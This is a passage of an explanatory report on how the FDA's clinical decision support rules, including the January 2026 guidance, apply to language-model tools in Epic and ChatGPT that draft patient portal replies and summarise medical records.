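# Do the FDA's clinical decision support rules fit language models that answer patients and summarise medical records?

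## What do these tools do, and when does software count as a medical device?

On 17 April 2023 Microsoft and Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health record systems, announced that they were building OpenAI's language models into Epic's software. Microsoft (2023) described two uses. One was a tool that drafts replies to the messages patients send through their hospital's online portal, and UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first to deploy it. The other let hospital managers use ordinary English to question SlicerDicer, Epic's tool for running reports across many patients' records. The work used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before.

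Clinical decision support is software that informs decisions about a patient's care. In the United States, some of it is a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets four criteria, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress wrote the exemption years before hospitals had software that could answer a patient's letter on almost any subject. Whether the exemption fits such software depends first on what the software does and what the law counts as a device.

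Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had a language model built into their record system in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 61% used generative AI inside their record system in 2025, roughly double the share a year earlier. The figure rises to 77% when tools that run outside the record system are included. About half of the hospitals responded to each survey, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest.

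Much of that growth came from software that listens to an appointment and drafts the visit note, which 73% of hospitals used in 2025. Smaller shares used language models to write portal messages (42%), summarise charts at nursing handovers (33%) or run a chatbot for patients (32%). Of the hospitals that generate portal messages, 77% use only the tool from the company that supplies their record system. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) puts Epic's share of the acute-care record market at 43.7%, so Epic's design choices reach many patients. Epic reports in *Real results right now* (2026) that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, which includes billing tools as well as clinical ones.

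Some of these products did not use GPT-4 for long. Ray Snider, a nursing director at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, reports in *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (2026) that Emory began work on Epic's draft-reply tool in July 2024 with GPT-3.5, changed to GPT-4 in August and moved to GPT-4o around the time the tool went live in September. GPT-4.1 followed in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 in April 2026. Other hospitals may be on a different schedule. Epic's public material is vague on this point, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page mentions only GPT-4, as an example.

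Epic now sells its AI as Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. Since March 2026, hospitals have also been able to switch on Ask Emmie, which uses patients' records to answer their health questions directly.

### One message and one record

Suppose a patient writes through MyChart, Epic's portal, to ask whether last week's blood test means a different dose of a medicine. The software first sorts the message. UW Health's early version had four classes: general questions, test results, medication and paperwork. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* reports that each class had its own prompt, which is the text the model receives. The software copied into the prompt the patient's question, items from the record such as name, age, allergies and medications, and the most recent clinical note. The model had no other information apart from its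 general training, so if the reason for the current dose was only in a note from two years earlier, the model did not have it.

Emory's later version has sixteen categories, and a message can belong to several of them. The dose question would fall under both medication and results, so the software would add the instructions and data for both categories to the prompt.

Those instructions shape the draft a good deal. A team of doctors, nurses and computer specialists at Emory told the model to write as an experienced provider in the department who knows the patient well, to keep any explanation of symptoms or a diagnosis very brief, and to leave a row of asterisks where the clinician should add something. The team wanted to prevent the tool from diagnosing or prescribing, but they also deleted lines from the original prompt that had the model simply ask the patient to book an appointment. This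 makes the drafts more useful, and it also means that the model attempts an answer more often.

The clinician then sees the patient's message and the draft, and can start from the draft or from a blank reply. At Emory, physicians, advanced practice providers and nurses can use the tool after they complete training, pass a quiz and attest that they understand its limits. When a message mentions symptoms that need investigation, Emory's policy is to phone the patient instead. The patient receives only what the clinician sends. WashU, a university in St. Louis that shares an Epic system with the hospital group BJC HealthCare, also says that a member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft first.

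Drafts no longer have to start with a patient's message. When clinicians at Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston hospital system, review laboratory or imaging results, Art drafts a plain-language explanation for the clinicians to edit.

Before an appointment, Epic's Art condenses the patient's chart, including material from other hospitals, into a short summary for the doctor. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that more than 300 organisations use these summaries. Clinicians can also ask questions about a single patient's chart. According to Becker's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, Epic planned for Art to answer these questions in 2026 using notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data.

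OpenAI launched its own connection to Epic's records on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) gives example questions, such as what has changed since a patient's last visit and which recent laboratory results to review before today's appointment. The clinician signs in with an Epic account, and the software retrieves notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results that the clinician already has permission to see. The model then writes a summary that cites the supporting entries in the chart. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is read-only, so it cannot change the record, order a drug or message the patient. The clinician remains responsible for reviewing the underlying record.

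Someone must press send before a draft reply reaches the patient, but a summary has no such step. It takes effect when the doctor reads it and decides which parts of the chart to open.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it becomes good at predicting how a passage continues. Given a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

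The program usually picks each token with some randomness, so it sometimes picks a less likely one, and everything after it builds on that choice. Two runs on the same message can therefore produce different drafts, which mostly differ in wording but sometimes also in substance. Changing the model has a larger effect. When Emory moved to GPT-5.1, the drafts grew longer and more often included advice on what to do if symptoms got worse, and staff had to rewrite the instructions.

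The same procedure can produce false statements, called hallucinations. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for its outside advisers on digital health, describes them as erroneous or false content that a model generates to fulfil a user's prompt. The model predicts likely text, and a likely sentence about a patient need not be true. Many people with high blood pressure take the same few drugs, so a sentence saying that the patient takes one of them will read naturally whether or not it is correct. Copying the chart into the prompt makes the correct version much more probable but does not guarantee it. The FDA gives an example close to the hospital tools, in which software meant to summarise a conversation between a clinician and a patient could hallucinate a diagnosis that neither of them raised. Software built to summarise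 would then have behaved as a diagnostic tool. This is a legal problem for the FDA as well as a clinical one, because a product's legal status depends first on its intended use.

### When software is a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for uses such as diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease or other conditions. Software can meet this definition without being part of a physical machine, and the FDA then calls it software as a medical device.

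Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which means its general purpose, judged from the objective intent of those legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can find that intent in what they claim, how they designed the product and the circumstances in which they distribute it. A disclaimer is therefore evidence of intended use, but other evidence can outweigh it.

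In a footnote to the 2023 announcement, Microsoft stated that the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Epic obtained the models, was for general-purpose use and was not intended as a medical device, and that customers were responsible for the regulatory compliance of whatever they built with it. The FDA takes a similar view. It calls a general-purpose model on which others build products a foundation model, and considers that such models generally have no specific medical purpose and so are not devices. A company that uses one in a product for diagnosis or treatment may well have made a device. If so, it is responsible for the device's safety, even if it knows little about the model's training data and has no control over the model.

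Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for administering a health care facility, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and decision support software that meets the four criteria.

For products that are devices, the FDA matches its demands to the risk. It assigns each to one of three classes, and the controls grow stricter from Class I, which includes dental floss, through Class II, which includes infusion pumps, to Class III, which includes implantable pacemakers. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can generally sell them without any review beforehand. The rest usually go through one of three routes:

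- In a 510(k) notification, which serves devices of low to moderate risk, the maker points to a similar device already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it.
- A De Novo request also serves low to moderate risk, but for a device that has no predicate. If the FDA grants it, later makers can use that device as their own predicate.
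- Premarket approval is the route for high-risk devices, and the most demanding. The maker has to supply enough evidence to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

A generative product with a new purpose, such as diagnosis across broad areas of medicine, has no obvious predicate, so the FDA expects new intended uses to go through De Novo or premarket approval.

Some products meet the legal definition of a medical device, but the FDA chooses for now not to enforce the requirements because it judges the risk to be low, a policy called enforcement discretion. Among generative tools, the FDA lists as possible examples software that automates simple tasks for health professionals and software that generates reminders for patients with chronic diseases. These products are still legally devices, and the FDA can later decide to enforce the requirements. The agency concentrates its oversight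 on software that analyses an individual patient's information and gives a professional a specific directive for diagnosis or treatment, or that gives a patient a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation directly.

Generative software can move from one group to another. The FDA discusses a phone app that reports whether the literature records an interaction between a herb and a drug the user enters. It generally exercises enforcement discretion over such apps. If the maker rebuilt the app on a language model for the same purpose but without adequate controls, it might also recommend a different combination of herb and drug. That would be treatment advice, which the maker had not claimed as a use and the FDA had not considered low-risk.

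The FDA applies these categories to each software function, meaning each distinct purpose of a product, rather than to the whole product. In its current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency notes that one product may contain both device functions and functions that are not devices. For example, a record system might suggest billing codes, which is administrative work, and also measure a suspected nodule on a CT scan, which is a device function. The FDA would review the scan function but not the billing function, although it may examine whether the billing function affects the safety of the scan function. A hospital could use the same version of GPT for billing suggestions, draft replies and record summaries, and the legal status of each would still depend on its purpose.

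This works well enough when each function has its own screen, but a chat window is harder to divide. A doctor can ask ChatGPT what changed since the last visit and then, in the same chat, ask which drug to start. OpenAI presents its hospital product as a help with clinical questions as well as summaries, so the second request is hardly a misuse. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that when a generative product's output is not well controlled, it can be difficult to establish the limits of its intended use, and therefore whether it is a device.

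## How does the FDA separate decision support from a device?

Congress created the exemption for decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and section 520(o)(1)(E) covers decision support.

Software companies had pressed for such a law for several years. The FDA held a public workshop on decision support in 2011, and the following year companies formed the Clinical Decision Support Coalition. The coalition argued that the FDA should not regulate software that is transparent enough for doctors to see how it arrived at a recommendation. Al-Faruque reports its reasoning in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (2023). If doctors can reach their own conclusions without relying on the software, a wrong decision is a matter of medical practice, which state medical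 boards oversee rather than the FDA. The FDA declined the proposal, so the coalition took it to Congress, and by its own account this led to the wording in the Act.

This origin helps explain why the statutory test has so little to do with accuracy. The test depends on what data the software uses, who reads the result and whether that reader can check it, and not directly on how often the software is right or how ill the patient is.

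The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, is one long sentence with an exception and three purposes. The FDA numbers these as four criteria, and a software function must meet all of them:

1. The function must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood) or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
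2. It must display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It must enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on any of them when making a decision about an individual patient.

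All four criteria depend on what the maker intends, so a tool does not become a device just because some doctors follow its advice without looking at the reasons.

The FDA's guidance on decision support explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may satisfy the statute in another way. But a maker that wrongly concludes its software is not a device may sell it without the required premarket review, so most companies start from the FDA's examples.

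### Criterion 1: no images, signals or patterns

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input. If the input includes an image, a signal or a pattern, the FDA treats the function as a device, even if its output is modest. Medical images include X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides, and ordinary photographs if the software analyses them for a medical purpose. A signal is the raw response of a sensor or laboratory instrument, such as the electrical activity that an electrocardiogram (ECG) picks up. A pattern is a series of measurements of a signal, such as an ECG waveform, a genetic sequence or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.

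Software may use the written result of a test, such as a radiologist's report or a potassium level in the patient's record, but it may not analyse the scan or work out the potassium level from the instrument's response.

Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA does not exempt a function that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings from a patient's record for signs of deterioration and alerts a professional. It does exempt a function that uses the age and average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to list follow-up options, such as an office visit or a breathing test. In January 2026 the FDA added that separate measurements, such as vital signs from different appointments, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, regard this as a clarification more than a change,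 because the FDA had already acknowledged a continuum between single and continuous samples in 2022.

The FDA has not said how many readings make a pattern, or how close together they must be. It considers software that estimates the size of a heart attack from several blood tests over 24 hours to be analysing a pattern, but not software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. Any tool that reads a whole medical record will process many series of repeated test results.

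### Criterion 2: medical information

The FDA divides the permitted input, medical information, into two kinds. Patient information is what professionals use in a patient's care, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries. Other medical information includes clinical studies, practice guidelines and similar material independently checked for accuracy and completeness.

Two of the FDA's examples from cancer care show how the type of input can determine whether software is a device. In the first, a doctor enters the mutation that an FDA-authorised test has found in a patient's lung cancer, and the software lists the approved treatments that the test is meant for. The mutation is medical information, so the function can qualify for the exemption. In the second, the software takes a file of the patient's genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved treatments.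 This input is a pattern, so the function is a device, even though its advice could be the same as in the first example.

The file of variants fails both Criterion 1 and Criterion 2. The guidance lists 32 device functions, and the FDA never faults one under Criterion 2 without also faulting it under Criterion 1, so none of them is a device because of Criterion 2 alone.

In 2022 the FDA limited patient information to the kind that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients. Under the 2026 version, information that rarely comes up in such conversations can also count if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care. Those sources include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, textbooks, and material from government agencies and professional organisations. A language model learns from a far wider range of text, and the FDA has not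 said in the guidance whether what a model learned in training counts as an input.

### Criterion 3: recommendations to a health professional

Criterion 3 concerns the output and its reader, who must be a health care professional. The FDA includes anyone whom a state or other authority licenses, registers or certifies to provide health care, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. Under the FDA's reading, software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is therefore a device, although the agency may not enforce the device rules against it under other policies. One of the FDA's examples is a calculator that works out an insulin dose for a diabetic patient to take.

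Under the FDA's Criterion 3, software should support a professional's judgement without directing it or aiming to replace it. It should offer information and options rather than a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive. A list of options qualifies, even if the software ranks them.

A function can qualify as decision support if it reads a patient's cholesterol levels and demographic details from the record and gives the doctor a list of suitable drugs. A function that takes a radiologist's score of a head scan in a suspected stroke and indicates whether the doctor should start a specific drug is a device, because it gives a single directive and does so in an emergency. Its input is acceptable because it consists only of written findings.

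The FDA also accepts many ordinary features of record systems under Criterion 3, including drug interaction warnings, screening reminders, and patient data reports and summaries such as discharge papers. These features must still meet the other three criteria.

### Criterion 4: a basis the professional can review

Software that lists options based on suitable information is still not exempt if the professional cannot check the basis for those options. The FDA recommends that the maker tell the user what the software is for and which patients it suits; what information it needs; how the maker developed and tested the algorithm; and, for each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and any missing data.

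Two of the FDA's examples are nearly the same product. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by analysing the reported outcomes in a database of clinical studies, and the other does the same for depression treatments. The chemotherapy software meets Criterion 4 because it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that most closely match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression software identifies the patient information it used but does not provide the full reports or show which studies match the patient best, so it is a device.

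Another example, closer to machine learning, is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses a summary of its performance. The FDA still calls it a device because the doctor cannot tell which items from the record the software used, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which variables most influenced the result.

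In the January 2026 guidance, the FDA asks for somewhat less detail than in 2022. A maker can now summarise the general approach at a level that suits the intended user, and should put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because they thought the 2022 version called for disclosures that were virtually impossible to make. But the three examples the FDA gives as meeting Criterion 4 all rest on something a clinician can look up or compare with the patient: practice guidelines, a set of studies, or a database of similar patients. A general-purpose language model need not rest on any such source.

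### From the first draft to the 2022 guidance

The FDA took almost six years to reach its final interpretation. It issued a first draft in December 2017 and a second on 27 September 2019. In the second, it proposed using a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, to sort software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences the decision. Under that draft, the FDA would not have enforced its device rules on some software that was legally a device, because the risk was low. The drafts also included a similar policy for certain tools that patients use themselves.

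The final guidance of 28 September 2022 dropped the borrowed scheme, which Ropes & Gray, in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022), describes as a source of significant confusion. But Akin Gump, in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), noted that the FDA had also narrowed the exemption and left out the policy of tolerating lower-risk software. Makers could no longer count on that policy if a tool narrowly failed one criterion.

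The 2022 guidance was strictest on Criterion 3. Software failed this criterion if it gave only one recommendation or was meant for time-critical decisions. Risk scores also failed, because the FDA regarded a patient's probability of having a disease as a specific diagnostic output.

The FDA based much of this on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The agency reasoned that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely than one who sees several to accept it without considering other information. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, King & Spalding pointed out an odd result of the rule on risk scores. Software could use a woman's family history and genetic status to recommend that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms, which implies that she is at high risk, but it became a device if it stated that risk as a number.

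### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets all the criteria, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion. The agency illustrates the policy with pairs of similar functions:

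| The FDA would not enforce device requirements | The FDA would still regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| Recommends one approved antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
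| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does so for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation | Also analyses the image, or draws on sources that no one can verify |

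Risk scores are acceptable in some cases. The FDA has deleted its 2022 statement that risk scores fail Criterion 3, but it has not said that they meet the criterion.

The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", and lawyers at Covington note that, as a result, makers do not know how to judge when one recommendation is enough. The policy is easiest to apply to software with fixed rules, because its maker can go through a treatment guideline in advance, find the cases where it leaves only one choice, and have the software list the options in all the others. A language model that answers open questions may give one option or five depending on the prompt and on chance, and no one will have decided beforehand whether that patient's case called for one option or several.

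The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and time-critical use from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. It now argues that professionals who must act at once have no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington observes that the result for urgent tools is the same as before, as do Gonzalez and Newberger. But the move limits the new policy of enforcement discretion, which covers only functions that meet the other criteria. A single recommendation in an emergency fails Criterion 4, so the policy does not cover it.

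It is unclear how urgent a prediction must be for the FDA to count it as time-critical. The FDA counts a prediction for the next 24 hours but not one for 90 days, and gives little guidance on periods in between. It also counts as time-critical a function that uses daily readings, for example from a wearable product, to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital.

The 6 January text was slightly inconsistent because one reference to time-critical decisions remained under Criterion 3. On 29 January the FDA removed the reference in a new version and called the change a minor correction. In its list of device functions, the FDA still describes several urgent tools as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

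Neither version mentions generative AI. The closest phrase, "AI/ML techniques", appears once, among the methods that a maker might describe to users under Criterion 4. The omission is surprising, since Makary had announced the revision as a measure for innovation in AI, and the FDA had discussed generative devices at length with its advisers in 2024. In *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, Danzis and Dworkin (2026) list other omissions, including medical chatbots for clinicians and consumers and AI tools that write referral letters. They think that the FDA's emphasis on accepted sources suits rule-based software but is harder to apply to systems that find complex patterns or use evidence not yet in any guideline. They suggest that the FDA may still be working out its approach or preparing separate guidance on AI.

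### Excluded by statute or left alone by choice

A tool that lists three antibiotics is Non-Device CDS if it meets all four criteria. This is the FDA's name for decision support that the statute excludes from the definition of a device. A tool that names the only suitable antibiotic is a device, but one the FDA has chosen not to regulate for now. A doctor might see no difference between the two tools if the FDA reviews neither.

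Lawyers sometimes blur the line between Non-Device CDS and devices under enforcement discretion. Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, tells clients that software with a single recommendation can now be Non-Device CDS. But the FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails Criterion 3, and announced only that it would not enforce the device requirements in certain cases. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency did not widen its reading of the criterion, but they point out that enforcement discretion leaves it free to change its mind.

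DLA Piper explains in *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion for one product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary. Danzis and Dworkin warn companies that the policy may not last from one administration to the next. The FDA announced the policy without first asking for public comment and could presumably reverse it the same way, even after a company has spent years building a product that relies on it.

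Congress made it harder, but not impossible, to regulate software that the statute excludes. Section 520(o)(3) lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the cabinet member responsible for the FDA, bring an excluded function back under regulation after finding that its use would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the reasons, the evidence and a proposed order. The public must then have at least 30 days to comment before the Secretary issues a final order or withdraws the proposal.

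In making the finding, the Secretary must consider:

- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software did not work as intended;
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgement;
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the information or recommendation;
- who will use the software, and in what setting.

The first factor includes the severity of harm, which the four criteria leave out. The power applies to decision support, electronic patient records, and software that stores or displays test results. It does not apply to administrative software or software that encourages a healthy lifestyle.

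Section 520(o)(4) also lets the FDA keep its authority, without such an order, over software that meets the legal criteria for Class III, the category for the highest-risk devices. A tool could therefore satisfy all four exclusion criteria and still be a device because of the danger it poses. Soon after the Act passed, Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* warned that the FDA had several ways to apply device requirements to exempted software. Congress also required a report on the risks and benefits of software that is not a device, and the American Hospital Association contributed to it with *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*.

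### The dispute over the FDA's reading

Much of the industry objected that the 2022 guidance regulated software that Congress had told the FDA to leave alone. King & Spalding argued that the FDA had added conditions to Criterion 3 that are not in the statute. The statute refers to software that supports or provides recommendations, and does not require more than one option, rule out risk scores or exclude urgent decisions. The firm also objected to the 2022 limit on patient information under Criterion 2, and thought a company challenging the guidance in court would have good arguments.

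On 6 February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw its clinical decision support guidance. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the coalition wanted the agency to confirm that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and still be exempt, and that urgency alone does not make software a device. In July 2023, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition, arguing that the guidance restricted doctors' professional speech in violation of the First Amendment.

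MedTech Dive reported that two developers found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful. Bayesian Health makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions from ECG data. The guidance clearly treats both kinds of tool as devices, so these developers perhaps had less to lose than companies that had hoped to be exempt.

The FDA rejected both petitions on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency defended its reading of Criterion 3 partly by noting that Congress used the plural "recommendations". It denied that the First Amendment protects the output of decision support software as speech, and said that even if it did, the guidance would survive a constitutional challenge. The FDA answered the complaint that it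 was impeding innovation by saying that innovation has no value without assurance that new devices are safe and effective.

The argument from the plural is weak on its own. Under the Dictionary Act, which sets general rules for reading federal statutes, plural words include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. The FDA's restriction on urgent decisions has its best support in the text of Criterion 4. Congress exempted only software whose maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on its recommendations, and a doctor with no time to check a recommendation has little choice but to rely primarily on it. The FDA moved the restriction to Criterion 4 in January 2026.

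The FDA's evidence for automation bias has also drawn criticism. Cooley observes that the agency still cites only one publication on the subject, a 2004 paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. This is thin support for a rule that affects every hospital in the country, though the concern may still be valid.

Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, had also accused the FDA of adding limits that are not in the statute. Danzis and Dworkin describe the 2026 revision as making narrow adjustments in response to some of these complaints. The industry got most of the practical result it wanted on single recommendations, but not the legal interpretation it wanted.

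Critics have also objected to how the FDA made the change. The 2022 guidance followed two drafts, although King & Spalding complained that the final version differed so much from the second draft that the agency should have issued a third. The FDA issued the 2026 revision without a draft, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes that were more than minor. They think the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but they also question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses may harm patients if no one has properly validated it. Anyone can still send the FDA comments on the guidance, but Covington's lawyers note that the agency may not act on them until it next revises the document.

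## Is a drafted reply to a patient decision support?

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, writes to her doctor through the hospital's portal. She asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for her knee pain. At the end she mentions that her stools have been dark for two days.

Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone on warfarin, so doctors usually advise against combining them. The dark stools matter more than the knee because they can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, which is dangerous when the blood clots slowly. They can also have a harmless cause, such as iron tablets. A nurse who noticed them would probably phone the patient the same day.

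The software puts the message, some items from the record and the latest clinic note into a prompt, and the model writes a draft. It might plausibly write any of these:

- an appointment offer, which suggests a visit to discuss the knee;
- general information, which explains that painkillers like ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin and that dark stools have several possible causes;
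- a specific instruction to avoid ibuprofen, take acetaminophen instead and go to an emergency department today.

The FDA classifies a software function by its intended use, not by each output. But a tool that writes free text has no fixed output, so the kind of draft its maker designed it to write provides much of the evidence of its intended use.

### The warfarin message and the four criteria

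Criterion 1 is easy to meet here because the inputs are all text and the patient's clotting tests come from separate visits. A photograph of the knee would be harder to fit, but Stanford's 2023 trial of Epic's tool avoided this problem by excluding messages with attachments (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*).

Criterion 2 is easier still, since a patient's question about her own medicines is plainly medical information.

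The drafts begin to differ at Criterion 3. The appointment offer contains no medical recommendation on its face. The general information resembles reference information about a condition and notices of drug interactions, both of which the FDA accepts. The specific instruction fails the criterion because it is a treatment directive.

The FDA's enforcement discretion for single recommendations could cover the instruction to avoid ibuprofen, because that may well be the only clinically appropriate choice. The advice to take acetaminophen is less likely to qualify, since a doctor could also suggest a gel or physiotherapy for the knee.

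The FDA gives a similar pair of examples for digoxin, a heart drug that is toxic at high levels. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be Non-Device CDS. Software that uses a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and digoxin level to assess the likelihood of poisoning, and indicates an antidote for those at high risk, is a device. A draft that warns about ibuprofen is like the potassium flag, while one that treats the dark stools as a probable bleed and tells the patient to go to hospital is closer to the poisoning software.

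A doctor needs little help to check that warfarin and ibuprofen interact badly, but under Criterion 4 the FDA still recommends that software with drug interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the drug labels on the government's DailyMed website. It also asks for details of inputs and missing data. The link and these details would be out of place in a letter to a patient, so the maker would have to show them to the clinician separately.

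Missing data could be a serious problem. If another hospital prescribed the warfarin, it may not be on the medication list, and the patient may not have thought to mention it. The model could then write that ibuprofen is fine, and nothing in the draft would show the clinician that the list was incomplete.

### Urgency that no one can know in advance

The FDA's rule that software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 is harder to apply to a reply tool. The maker intends the tool for an ordinary inbox, and no one knows that a message is urgent until someone has read it, as with this patient, who presented hers as a question about a knee.

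The wording of the guidance favours the maker, because it refers to functions *intended* for a critical, time-sensitive task. But the FDA has not explained how it would treat a function whose inputs are mostly routine but occasionally urgent. Stanford's version sorted messages into the same four classes as UW Health's, and none of those classes was for emergencies.

A maker could add a filter that recognises alarming symptoms, holds back the draft and alerts a nurse. This would be a sensible precaution, but the filter could well count as a device. The FDA's examples of device functions include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. Stomach bleeding in a patient on warfarin can also be life-threatening. Legally, the easiest course is to leave the filter out and rely on the clinician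 to notice the last line of the message.

The draft that tells the patient to go to hospital is probably the safest for the patient and the hardest to defend as Non-Device CDS. The draft that offers an appointment is the easiest to defend, but a patient with a bleed who accepts a visit next week could die before then.

### Administrative support

The four criteria matter only if the draft is decision support. A maker could argue that it is office work. Section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Act excludes software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility", such as software for billing, appointment schedules, admissions and laboratory workflow. This exclusion would suit makers because it does not require a professional to review anything.

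Patient messages are not among the examples, but the list begins with "including", so it is not complete. Some replies are clearly administrative, such as a draft confirming that the clinic has received a form. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* describes many of the messages that clinicians receive as administrative or routine.

The FDA has written very little about this exclusion. *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) notes that the FDA had never considered most of these functions to be devices, and then discusses only laboratory systems. That discussion counts against a broad reading, because laboratory software that stores or displays results is not a device, but a function that analyses data from a medical device to flag an abnormal value still is. Software that interprets a patient's results is therefore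 not excluded just because it is used in an administrative setting. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online questionnaire for software makers, quotes the statutory list and does not mention messages.

Drafted replies appear under administrative support in the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), which Congress requires every two years. The FDA describes a public comment that cited a study of drafted replies as a sign of what generative AI could do for administrative work. The findings match those of a study at UC San Diego, although the FDA's footnote cites an unrelated paper on screening patients for clinical trials. The passage is weak evidence of the agency's view, because the FDA was summarising someone else's comment and warns in the report that a product's inclusion does not mean it has no device functions.

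According to Covington, the FDA has also signalled that some clinical documentation software is administrative support. But documentation records a patient's care, whereas a reply to the warfarin message answers a medical question and may change what the patient does that evening.

If the FDA treated draft replies as administrative, it would learn little about any harm they caused. No one has to report adverse events from non-device software, so the agency acknowledges that its report may undercount them. In July 2026 it asked for information for the next edition. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), the topics included escalation, oversight of software recommendations and overreliance.

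### Advice to the clinician or to the patient

The draft could also be a recommendation to the clinician who edits it. The FDA's January 2026 guidance never mentions patient messages, but one of its examples of acceptable software is similar. The software gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble discharge papers. These papers go to the patient, as a reply does, but the FDA still treats the professional as the user. Several examples under enforcement discretion also involve text for a professional to review, revise and finalise, such as a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment.

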